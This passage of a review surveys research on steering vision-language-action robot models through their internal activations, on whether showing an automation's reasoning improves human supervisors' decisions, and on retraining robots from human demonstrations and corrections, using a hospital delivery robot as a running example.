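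The first test used OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters, in ten long simulated tasks. The gripper moved 27.7% further on average, and up to 148.5% further, with the "fast" neurons turned up than with the "slow" ones. All ten comparisons were statistically significant, but the effect sizes ranged from under 0.1 to 1.4 standard deviations. These figures compare "fast" with "slow", so they don't show how much either setting changed the robot's normal speed.

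The choice of layer also mattered. Increasing the activation of "up" neurons in the early layers alone moved the gripper by only 0.007 on the study's scale, compared with 0.086 for the late layers and 0.098 for all layers.

For tests on a real UR5 arm, the researchers further trained π0-FAST, a version of π0, on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without labeling these differences in the instructions. Over ten runs per setting, steering with "low" produced the lowest paths and "slow" the smallest movements per step, but "high" and "fast" gave much the same results as no steering. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have represented its normal movement as high and fast. Turning up random neurons had little effect, and adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering.

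In the speed test, however, the arm carried out only the unsteered actions. The researchers computed the steered actions alongside them and measured how large those movements would have been. The test therefore shows that steering changed the network's output, but it does not show that the arm could finish the task at the slower speed.

### Keeping a feature within a range

Fixing an activation at a large value is a crude way to steer, because the change is the same whether or not the robot needs it. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) make the smallest change that brings a probe's estimate into a chosen range, and change nothing if it is already there.

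Suppose a probe estimates the delivery robot's speed as 3x₁ + 4x₂ from two activations. The estimate is 0.85 metres per second and the operator wants at most 0.6. The smallest correction is

(0.6 − 0.85) × (3, 4) / (3² + 4²) = (−0.03, −0.04)

Adding these numbers to the two activations lowers the estimate by exactly 0.25. In a simulator and on a real arm, this method kept π0.5 within the chosen ranges more often while preserving its task performance, and it added about 1% to the computing time.

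The method resembles a safety filter, but it guarantees only that the probe's estimate of the speed stays under the cap. The robot could still exceed the cap if the probe is wrong or the later layers do not respond as expected. A filter on the wheel commands would enforce the cap regardless of what happened inside the network. Steering is more promising for properties that nobody can read from a motor command, such as how the robot grasps an object or which object it chooses.

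*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether researchers could control which object a robot chooses. It represents each feature with three numbers instead of one, because quantities such as the gripper's position vary in several directions at once. In 60 trials, the instruction named one object, such as an apple, and the researchers altered the activations for that word to redirect the robot to another, such as a banana. The robot put the second object in the basket in 93.3% of trials, compared with 75.0% when they used an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

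This steering is precise, but an operator who wanted the banana could type "banana". The result is more useful as insight, because it shows an engineer where the object's identity enters the computation. The researchers could also redirect the arm's first predicted movements with two other edits. One changed the activations for image patches, which altered where the network located each object, and the other changed a late activation that represented the target position. They did not test either edit over a whole task.

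### Replaying one task during another

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compares five VLAs (π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5) and ACT, a small policy without language, to find out which activations determine a robot's behaviour. The comparison used more than 420,000 attempts at tasks, almost all in simulation.

In the main experiment, researchers recorded a network's activations during one task and copied them into the same network at every step of a different task. For π0.5, they replaced the activations in the last two of the 18 layers in the action expert, the part that generates movements. The robot's movements then resembled the recorded task more than the instructed one in 99.6% of cases, and it completed the instructed task only 2.6% of the time. Random activations of the same size did not redirect it.

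The other models gave less clear results. OpenVLA-OFT followed the recorded task in 96.4% of cases and X-VLA in 99.8%, but these figures leave out moments when the movement resembled both tasks about equally. With those moments included, they fall to 77.9% and 39.5%. SmolVLA and GR00T followed the recorded task in only 52.1% and 57.0% of cases, even with those moments left out.

Grant and colleagues told a real UR10e arm running π0.5 to stack blocks, but copied in activations recorded during another task, putting a soft toy in a bowl. The robot reached for the toy in all 26 attempts. It put the toy in the bowl in 18 of them, and in the other eight it did something else only after failing to grasp the toy. When they swapped the two tasks, the robot stacked the blocks in all 26 attempts. They then moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres, and in all 50 attempts the arm went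 to the old position, even if nothing was there. They conclude that the activations represent a path to fixed coordinates and not a task such as "pick up the toy".

That conclusion is sound for the last layers, but it reveals less about the robot's normal behaviour than it may seem to, because only a final conversion into movements follows those layers. Grant and colleagues report that copying both layers' activations, along with the random noise that π0.5 starts each action from, reproduced the recorded action exactly in simulation. They copied the noise on the real arm too, so the robot was in effect replaying old commands and could not have responded to the toy's new position. Without the copied activations, the same policy went to the moved toy.

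LIBERO-PRO, an outside benchmark, provides better evidence of brittleness. Moving the objects in its tasks cut π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%.

Copying or adding activations earlier in the network gave more flexible control. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, then added a single activation pattern to an early layer of the part that processes images and language. π0.5 completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 139 with the real instruction and 6 with a random pattern. Similar edits restored the goal in four of the five VLAs. The researchers did not test whether such an edit could override a conflicting instruction.

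### Information that the robot does not use

Grant and colleagues also varied the instructions, for instance by leaving them empty, adding "don't" or naming a different object. A linear probe on the late layers of each VLA could identify the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy, but these changes often had little effect on what the robots did. When told not to do a task, π0.5 completed it in 96.7% of 30 attempts, compared with 86.7% when told to do it.

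The probe is not enough to support the researchers' inference that the model's grounding, its ability to connect words with the scene, is intact and that the problem lies later, in the action pathway. The probe identified the kind of instruction, which it could do by detecting the word "don't" or an absence of words, even if the network had never connected "don't" with the task. A more direct test would probe for which object the instruction names and where that object is, then alter that information and see whether the arm goes somewhere else.

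Whether a robot uses a piece of information can also depend on the scene. In tasks where the objects in view largely suggested what to do, π0.5 succeeded 31.6% of the time with an empty instruction and 91.0% with the correct one. Where the same scene allowed several goals, it succeeded 5.8% of the time with an empty instruction and 92.6% with the correct one. An engineer who finds that the instruction has little effect in one scene can't assume the same in another.

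Even a small part of the activations can carry information the robot needs. Grant and colleagues trained autoencoders on π0.5's activations, averaged over the 50 steps of movement it plans at once. The autoencoders accounted for more than 95% of the variation, but when the researchers ran the robot on the rebuilt activations, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had removed the differences between steps, such as approaching an object and gripping it. Autoencoders that treated each step separately kept the success rate at 81.3%.

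### What a changed instruction does inside the network

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the layers where language affects the action. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and altered the instructions for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 in five ways: using a synonym, using a more general word, reversing a direction, naming an absent object, or deleting the instruction. They then patched layers of the action expert and measured how the predicted action changed relative to the demonstration.

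Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and empty instructions, but much less to rephrased instructions or ones that named absent objects. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the right one, although a person would want the robot to treat those two instructions very differently.

GR00T responded mostly in about the first ten of its 32 layers, and its peaks followed the layers that bring in information from the images and the instruction. π0.5 responded mainly in its earliest layers and some later ones. π0.5 was more sensitive to changed verbs, while GR00T was more sensitive to changed nouns.

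The results for π0.5 are less certain. Patching every layer takes a lot of computing time, so Wulff and Cangelosi first used a faster approximation, then checked selected layers by patching them. The two methods agreed closely for GR00T, with a correlation of 0.95, but the correlation for π0.5 was only 0.09. For reversed directions in π0.5, the methods disagreed even about whether the effect was positive or negative.

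The study shows that language influences the robot's actions, but not that the models interpret instructions correctly. If an engineer changes "left" to "right", the robot will depart from the original demonstration whether it follows the new instruction or responds to it incorrectly. To tell which happened, researchers would need to let the robot act on the new instruction and see where it goes.

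### Side effects and transfer

Steering can damage skills that nobody meant to change. Grant and colleagues mixed another task's activations into π0.5 at quarter strength. This redirected the robot in only 4 of 35 attempts, but it cut successes at the instructed task from 34 to 19. Reversing autoencoder features in π0.5's action expert and tripling their strength lowered its success rate by 84 percentage points, while the same change lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by only 6.

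A side effect may also go unnoticed in ordinary tests. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* describes a feature that is active when π0.5 recovers from a failed grasp. The researchers used it to find these recoveries in the training data, then trained a new version of the robot that did not learn from them. If someone closed its gripper too early, the new version took roughly four to seven times as long to reopen it, depending on which of the paper's two sets of figures is right. Yet it completed all 20 undisturbed trials, compared with 90% for the unmodified robot. The researchers removed this skill on purpose, but an engineer who removed it by accident would not notice the loss from the success rate in undisturbed trials.

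Controls built for one robot may not work on another. Häon and colleagues found that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks, and that a group of "slow" neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". In X-VLA, an autoencoder trained on one set of simulated tasks accounted for 99% of the variation in the first layer's activations on those tasks, but only 34% with a different simulated robot. In deeper layers, it was no better than always predicting the average.

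Engineers can use activations to choose which parts of the network to retrain, instead of intervening while the robot is operating. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) used 20 demonstrations to choose 20 of π0.5's 144 attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the input. They then retrained parts of the network associated with those heads. The robot succeeded at placing a cube in a bowl in 80% of attempts, compared with 65% after standard retraining, but at pressing a button in 85%, compared with 90%. Each figure comes from 40 attempts. The change is lasting, so an operator can't adjust it during the task.

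### Could an operator use these controls?

For now, these tools give control to engineers who can record a network's activations and test the effects of changing them. An operator can't do much with "set these 20 neurons to 10". She would need a control with a familiar name, such as "carry lower", and tests on her robot showing how much lower the arm moves, how often it still completes the task, and what else changes. Engineers would have to repeat the tests after retraining the robot, because the same neurons might no longer have the same effect.

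In the experiments described here, researchers rather than operators chose the features and settings, so the results don't show whether an operator would pick the right control or notice in time that it had failed. A useful trial would compare activation steering with the controls operators already have, such as a speed cap, a reworded instruction or, on robots that write their reasoning, a corrected plan.

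## Do supervisors make better decisions when a robot shows its reasoning?

Supervisors often make better decisions when a machine shows its reasoning, mostly because they accept more of its good advice. They seldom get better at rejecting its bad advice, and in some experiments they got worse. Researchers who have reviewed this work disagree about whether transparency (showing an operator the robot's goals, reasons or expected outcomes during operation) helps on average.

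Most of the experiments used simulated vehicles and advice that researchers had scripted. The reasons on the screen therefore matched the advice by design, but the reasons shown for a learned policy's decisions may not match how it made them.

### Goals, reasons and projected outcomes

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening around them and what will happen next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) traces the standard account to Endsley, who in 1995 divided situation awareness into perception, comprehension and projection. For example, a supervisor watching the delivery robot on a screen perceives a nurse three metres ahead, comprehends that the robot is moving aside for her, and projects that they will pass without touching.

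The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, published in 2014, sets out what a machine should display to support this awareness. It has three levels, which for the delivery robot might look like this:

- Level 1 gives the goal and current intention: "Taking medicine to Ward 3."
- Level 2 adds the reason: "Passing on the left because a trolley blocks the right."
- Level 3 adds the projected outcome: "Will reach the lift in 40 seconds."

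Some designers also display how uncertain the machine is. The model's developers tested such displays in two experiments, reported in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017). Transparency could improve operators' performance without making their workload feel heavier. It also raised their trust, but displaying uncertainty did not raise it further.

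*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate link between situation awareness and task performance, so better awareness does not guarantee a better decision. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) describe an experiment in which transparency improved awareness on one common measure but not on another. They suggest that the second, which asks people to rate their own awareness, may instead measure their confidence in it.

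### Advice that is right three times in four

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 students to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it, as well as how much each of these mattered for the mission and conditions such as rain along the route. A program called the Recommender proposed one vehicle, and participants had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. After each mission they found out whether they had chosen correctly.

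The Recommender was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, participants saw only how much weight it gave each factor. In the other half, they also saw bar charts showing what it had calculated for each vehicle and which conditions it had included. If it had left out the rain, the chart had no rain symbol, so participants could catch the mistake by comparing the chart with the map.

| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
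|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time to reach a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for rejecting wrong advice. Overall, participants chose the better vehicle in about 82.5% of missions with low transparency and 86.5% with high transparency. Someone who accepted every proposal would have scored 75%.

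In training, without any advice, the same people chose correctly about 83% of the time. Advice with little transparency therefore seems to have made their decisions faster but no more accurate. The comparison is rough because they had less practice during training, but it suggests that people need to see some of a machine's reasoning before they can combine its advice with their own judgement.

About half of the participants also saw a confidence label. They had learned that "highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although participants did use them. When the Recommender was highly confident, participants accepted more of its right advice (91%, compared with 87% when it was less confident) but rejected less of its wrong advice (64%, compared with 74%), so the gains and losses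 roughly cancelled out.

Confidence information helped pilots in an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which an aid advised them about ice on the aircraft. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it. Advice that is right 60% of the time is still worth accepting unless the person knows something the machine has missed. A low-confidence label can prompt people to look harder, but it doesn't indicate what they will find. Participants did not make better use of the charts when confidence was low.

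### More good decisions, but no more errors caught

Suppose the hospital's delivery robots propose 100 route changes in a week, of which 75 are right and 25 are wrong. Without explanations, the supervisor accepts 60 of the right proposals and rejects 15 of the wrong ones, making 75 good decisions. When the robots show their reasons, she accepts 69 of the right proposals and still rejects 15 of the wrong ones. She now makes 84 good decisions, but she accepts ten wrong proposals, as she did before.

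How much the supervisor has gained depends on how much time each kind of mistake wastes. For example, rejecting a right proposal might waste one minute, and accepting a wrong one might waste ten.

| Way of deciding | Right proposals accepted, of 75 | Wrong proposals rejected, of 25 | Good decisions | Minutes wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasons | 60 | 15 | 75 | 115 |
| With reasons | 69 | 15 | 84 | 106 |
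| Accepting everything | 75 | 0 | 75 | 250 |
| With a display that exposes errors | 60 | 20 | 80 | 65 |

The supervisor makes fewer good decisions with the display in the last row than with the robots' reasons, but the display saves far more time because the supervisor catches five more wrong routes. The difference would matter even more if wrong routes endangered patients. A hospital that compared displays only by the share of good decisions would therefore buy the wrong one.

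Researchers often report two other quantities, which can hide this problem. Let H be the share of right proposals that a person accepts and F the share of wrong proposals that she accepts. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Sensitivity measures how well the supervisor tells right advice from wrong, and a more negative bias means a stronger tendency to agree. In the example, H rises from 0.80 to 0.92 while F stays at 0.40, so sensitivity rises from 1.09 to 1.66 and bias moves from −0.29 to −0.58. Researchers could truthfully report that the supervisor had become better at telling right advice from wrong, although she still accepted 40% of the wrong advice.

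Real experiments often follow this pattern. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined six experiments that used versions of the vehicle task. With more transparency, people accepted more correct advice, had higher sensitivity and were more biased towards agreeing, but they did not reject more wrong advice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an experiment on the same kind of task, people accepted 94% of correct advice with high transparency and 88% with medium transparency. Transparency again had no significant overall effect on how much wrong advice they rejected.

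### When people accept more wrong advice

Transparency can also make people worse at catching errors. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people given more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and had lower sensitivity. They suggest that people do not always study the extra information closely enough to check the advice. A chart of calculations may even reassure people who have not checked them.

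Experiments with RoboLeader, a software agent that helps people direct a convoy, suggest that the content of the explanation matters. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised three simulated vehicles while RoboLeader suggested detours, some of them wrong. Each group saw a different amount of its reasoning.

In the first experiment, participants had information only about events on their current route. Those who saw RoboLeader's reasons were less complacent, or less likely to accept a bad detour without question. But when the display added information that made the situation ambiguous, complacency returned, performance fell and people's trust matched RoboLeader's reliability less well.

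In the second experiment, participants could also see information about the suggested route. RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. This may be because reasons help most when they give supervisors a fact they need and can't see for themselves, and these participants could already compare the two routes.

Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether people pay closer attention to reasons they have asked for, in two experiments with 73 and 88 students and advice that was right 80% of the time. Letting participants choose whether to see a detailed display did not improve their accuracy. When they had the choice, they asked for the display on 41% of missions, more often when a mission looked difficult. In the second experiment, 21 people never asked for it and 12 always did. A larger financial penalty for mistakes did not make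 people ask for it more often.

### Why the reviews disagree

Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments in safety-critical work that met their criteria. In six, participants responded to proposals; in five, they supervised a machine and could step in; and in the other six, they only watched. Results were promising for people who responded to proposals or supervised, generally without extra workload, and weaker for people who only watched. The experiments had between 10 and 176 participants, and 12 of the 17 used students or other people without professional experience of the task. The review describes the results without averaging them.

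Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) did calculate averages, from a much larger set of 81 studies. Short (2026) reports their main effect sizes in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a thesis that Wickens co-supervised. For effect sizes of this kind, 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.8 as large.

| Effect of more transparency on | Overall | Routine operation | When the automation fails |
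|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

Errors fall substantially on average, but by less than half as much when the automation fails, which is when a supervisor is most needed. Dependence on the automation also rises most when it fails. These two results are hard to reconcile, because people who depend more on a failed machine should make more errors. The two figures may come from different experiments.

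Rajabiyazdi reached a more sceptical conclusion in a University of Toronto dissertation, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (2023). Rajabiyazdi started with 46 experiments and sorted them by what they compared, for example a display with one extra type of information against the same display without it. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi reports that an analysis of ten comparable studies gave no grounds to conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

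These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because failing to establish a benefit from ten studies is different from showing that there is none. Suppose the true effect averages 0.4 but varies from system to system with a standard deviation of 0.6, and that chance adds a variance of 0.1 to each experiment's result. The standard error of the average over k experiments is then

√((0.6² + 0.1) / k)

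With ten experiments, the standard error is 0.21 and the 95% interval for the average effect runs from about −0.02 to 0.82. Because that interval includes zero, a researcher could not conclude that transparency helps. With 81 experiments, the standard error is 0.08 and the interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.55, which excludes zero. Two teams could therefore reach different conclusions about the same effect.

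For a hospital choosing a new robot, the variation between systems matters more than the average. With these invented numbers, the true effect in 95% of systems would lie between about −0.8 and 1.6, so a new display could easily do harm even though displays help on average. An average over very different displays and tasks describes none of them well, and Rajabiyazdi's selection of comparable studies addresses this problem.

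The average effect could also look larger than it is if studies that found no benefit went unpublished. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed this risk when presenting the analysis. Tatasciore and colleagues reduced it in their own series of experiments by including two new ones that found no significant improvement in sensitivity.

### Operators with several things to watch

Pilots manage many tasks at once, unlike a student choosing between two vehicles. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators on a computer exercise with four simultaneous tasks. Software estimated each aviator's workload and could take over part of the work. The display showed what the software was doing and why in some sessions but not in others. The researchers also varied whether the aviators could agree to each handover or the software forced it on them.

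Displaying the automation's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload, contrary to the researchers' expectations, and made them worse at monitoring, multitasking, and understanding and anticipating the situation. Voluntary handovers preserved their understanding and helped them rely on the software more appropriately. The best combination was a voluntary handover without the display, and the worst was a forced handover with it.

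Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the reasons by default and showing them on demand or in selected phases of flight. This would avoid much of the extra workload, but the vehicle experiments suggest that people may not make better decisions just because they can ask for more detail. Letting people agree to a transfer of control may be more useful, since an aviator who has just agreed to hand over a task knows that they no longer control it.

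*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with nuclear power operators in a full-scale simulator. Van de Merwe and colleagues summarise the results, which were mixed. When information about the automation appeared beside the components it controlled, operators responded faster to faults, noticed more problems and reported less workload. In the third experiment, separate screens showed what an automated agent was doing as it started up the whole plant. These screens gave no clear benefit when operators had to respond to faults, and operators noticed fewer problems and checked the system less often.

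The location of the information may explain part of the difference, because operators can't watch the plant while looking at another screen. The scale of the automation changed too, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of the screens. Divided attention may also be why experts built more slowly with explanations in the Minecraft study by Paleja and colleagues.

### From scripted advice to learned policies

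Nine of the 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues came from military research and only one from robotics. Some experiments use physical robots, but these robots often follow written rules. In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) had 18 students work in pairs to move objects with nine small robots. Participants rated the information as better and the work as less effort when displays showed them what the robots and their partner were doing than when they had no such displays.

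The robots moved each object by going through a fixed series of states, such as reaching it, approaching it and pushing it. A label that names the current state is faithful because the state determines what the robot does. A learned policy has no such list of states, so its developers have to obtain the explanation some other way. The driving models described earlier often wrote text that did not match their planned paths.

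Scripted errors are also easier to catch than many errors of a learned policy. When the Recommender overlooked rain, its chart had a visible gap. If the delivery robot mistakes a reflection for an obstacle, its display may read "Obstacle ahead, passing on the left", which matches its movement and doesn't reveal the mistake. The supervisor could catch it only by comparing the display with the camera image and seeing that the corridor is empty.

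The Recommender's mistakes also came at a steady rate, so participants could learn how far to trust it. A learned policy, however, may work perfectly for months and then fail repeatedly after someone changes the lamps. A supervisor who has learned to accept its proposals will be poorly prepared for those failures.

Experiments with learned models have had mixed results. Rajabiyazdi asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge the condition of hydraulic parts with help from a trained model, and showed them the model's rules, the weights it gave to different measurements, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that this information improved decisions, trust or workload. CW-Net, the self-driving planner that displays named concepts, helped people understand and predict surprising behaviour, but they were not asked to accept or reject decisions while the car was driving. In *The Effect of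 Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024), Haag also describes the evidence on AI explanations in general as inconsistent.

The tendency to agree with the machine is more likely to carry over to robots than the gains in accuracy, because it depends on people rather than on how the machine produced its reasons. The participants who could not spot false statements in a language model's explanations of a robot would have had little chance of catching a bad decision from them.

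### When the right understanding comes too late

In automated driving, takeover time is the time a driver needs to regain effective control after a warning or a failure. Reading an explanation can add to that time. Suppose a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour fails to detect a stopped vehicle 60 metres ahead. The driver takes one second to look up, two seconds to read the display and realise what the car has missed, and another second to brake. By then the car has covered 56 metres and needs another 14 to stop, so it hits the vehicle at about 41 kilometres per hour, even though the driver understood the fault. If she had braked without reading the display, the car would have stopped after 42 metres.

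These numbers are invented, and a driver who already knew that the car misses stopped vehicles might react faster than either. Existing transparency studies don't settle how often that happens. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues includes two driving studies, but participants only watched the car and never had to take over. With more transparency, operators of uninhabited aircraft began evasive manoeuvres sooner in one study, but people managing several vehicles responded to proposals more slowly in another.

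Even before an explanation appears, drivers may also be poorly prepared to respond. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an "automation conundrum" in which supervisors become less likely to notice a problem and step in effectively as the automation becomes more reliable. Short cites evidence that people who trust automation too much react late to its errors or not at all. On drivers' workload, however, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on whether partial automation gives drivers too much or too little mental work.

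In the vehicle-task experiments in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. They used the advice less accurately with 12 seconds. High transparency improved accuracy overall but did not offset the harm from time pressure.

Even with a good display and no time pressure, a person can take too long to decide whether to stop a robot. Participants in the 2024 experiment took almost 11 seconds to reach a correct decision with high transparency. A delivery robot three metres from the nurse and moving towards her at 0.6 metres per second would be half a metre away in just over four seconds. A supervisor would probably decide faster than the participants did, because deciding whether to stop a robot is simpler than comparing two vehicles on three criteria. Still, she would have little time to read a reason, and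 a safety filter would be a better way to prevent the collision because it can act much faster than a person.

She could use the same explanation more effectively that evening, when she has a recording and no other robots to watch. She can pause at the moment the robot swung left, compare the explanation with the camera image and ask an engineer to rerun the policy without the reflection. None of the experiments described here gave people the same explanation both live and afterwards, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

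Reviewing a recording can't undo a collision, and it reveals a fault only if someone chooses the right recording. Hospitals would naturally review the runs that ended badly. That would miss cases like the self-driving car that stopped for a cyclist only because of its emergency system, since the run ended safely. To find such faults, reviewers also need to check a sample of successful runs, and runs in which a safety filter or a person had to intervene.

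## Do explanations help people correct and retrain a robot?

Explanations can help people correct a robot, especially when they make clear what to do next. In one experiment, untrained people fixed one particular failure about three times as often after a detailed message as after a short one. The evidence on retraining is weaker. People can direct their teaching at a gap the robot has reported, but in the one direct test this improved the robot only slightly. People also often accept updates that make a robot worse, unless they see an example that shows the difference.

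Retraining a robot changes its policy, so both good and bad corrections last, whereas editing its written plan changes what it does on that occasion.

### How a robot learns from a person's choices

A robot can learn what people want by estimating a reward from their choices. Engineers list features of a route, such as its length or its distance from people, and write the reward as a weighted sum:

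R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₖφₖ

Each φ is the value of a feature, and each θ weights that feature by how much the person cares about it. The person demonstrates a route, says which of two routes she prefers, or pushes the robot onto a different path. Software then searches for weights that make her choice likely, often assuming that people choose a route with probability proportional to exp(R). The robot then computes a new policy from the new weights.

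Suppose a porter teaches the delivery robot to pass the nurse, and the reward has two features: the clearance from her in metres, and the number of metres driven on wet floor. Passing on the right gives a clearance of 1.0 and passing on the left gives 0.4. The porter always drives right, and the floor is always dry. The odds of choosing right over left are then

exp(θ₁ × (1.0 − 0.4) + θ₂ × (0 − 0)) = exp(0.6θ₁)

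Because the demonstrations all took place on a dry floor, the wet-floor weight θ₂ has no effect on their scores, and θ₂ = 0 and θ₂ = −1 match them equally well. A cleaner then mops three metres of the right-hand side. If θ₁ is 1, the right-hand route scores 1.0 with θ₂ = 0 and −2.0 with θ₂ = −1, while the left-hand route scores 0.4 with both. Although the robot has copied the porter perfectly, it has no basis for deciding whether to drive through the water, and even a hundred more lessons on a dry floor would not give it one.

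### Asking for the missing lesson

A feature can also vary during the lessons without teaching the robot much, because the teacher was busy with something else. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person who carefully keeps a coffee cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or had too much else to control. Their method looks for such features and asks about them:

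1. The software measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. If the porter's clearances from the nurse are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres, the variance is about 0.007. If his distances from a trolley are 0.2, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.7 metres, it is 0.42, which suggests that he was not attending to the trolley.
2. It compares these variances with those from simulated teachers who did or did not attend to each feature, and picks the most probable set of neglected features. A language model first removes features that don't matter for the task.
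3. The robot names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.
4. The software relies on the new demonstrations mainly for that feature and on the old ones for the rest.

This check would probably miss the wet floor. The wet-floor value was zero in every lesson, so it had no variance and would look like something the porter had controlled very well.

Merker and colleagues compared three ways for a robot to request demonstrations. Twelve people guided a real Franka robot arm as it carried a mug. All of them knew the four goals: keep the mug upright, low, away from people and away from electronics. In one condition, the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance. In another, participants first watched the robot's current behaviour. In the third, an experimenter read out an explanation that named the feature the robot was uncertain about. The researchers had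 chosen that feature, so the explanation was always right.

| Request | Change in reward after retraining | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Reward here means the true reward of the routes the retrained robot would choose, as a share of the range of possible rewards. Only the explanation led to an improvement, and its advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant. Workload and preference did not differ significantly.

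Much of the improvement came from step 4, which the researchers applied only in the explanation condition because the software had no information in the other conditions about what people had been asked to focus on. Without that step, the demonstrations given after an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as the other demonstrations did. When Merker and colleagues applied it in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation therefore seems to help largely by letting the software interpret the demonstrations correctly.

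The explanations changed people's demonstrations, with mixed results. After an explanation, most people said they had emphasised the named feature, whereas people who had watched the robot often picked the wrong one. But the average distance from the named object hardly changed, and distances varied more from person to person. Some participants kept a safe working distance from the laptop, while others stayed as far away as they could. The explanation "I am uncertain how to handle" the laptop didn't specify which of these the robot needed to see.

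Another approach is to show people everything the system has learned. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system a shared physical activity, then inspected and corrected a narrated version of what it had learned. Most had time for only one round of corrections. The programs became significantly more complete (by 16.7%), but the 6.9% gain in correctness was not significant.

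### One push can teach several lessons

A correction can damage behaviour that was already right. If the porter pushes the delivery robot away from the nurse, he also pushes it towards the wall and makes its route longer. Software that adjusts every weight in proportion to the change in its feature will teach the robot to keep away from nurses, but also to favour longer routes and routes close to walls.

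Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, tried to prevent this by updating only the feature that a push changed most. In two tasks, twelve people corrected a robot arm that was carrying a cup too high and, in one of the tasks, also at the wrong angle. Updating one feature at a time moved the weights in the wrong direction significantly less often than updating all of them. It also gave a more accurate final reward when both height and angle needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, the robot learned the angle better but the height worse.

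In an earlier experiment with ten people, Losey and colleagues compared a robot that learned from pushes with one that returned to its original plan. People needed less effort to correct the learning robot and felt it understood them much better (5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7). They did not find it more predictable, so they gained some control without any sign of better insight.

A robot's software can also be designed to learn less from a person's push when none of its features explains the push well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) reports that this reduced unintended learning.

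In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let the person change the scene instead of the robot's path. Suppose a laptop and a cup stand side by side and the arm should avoid only the laptop. Dragging the arm away from both can't show which object mattered, and none of the models they tested learned this from such corrections. If the person moves the laptop while the arm repeats the same motion, the laptop is the only possible reason for the edit. One of their models learned roughly the right preference from edits like this. Ngui and colleagues made all the edits themselves, so it is unknown whether other people would choose useful ones.

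### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

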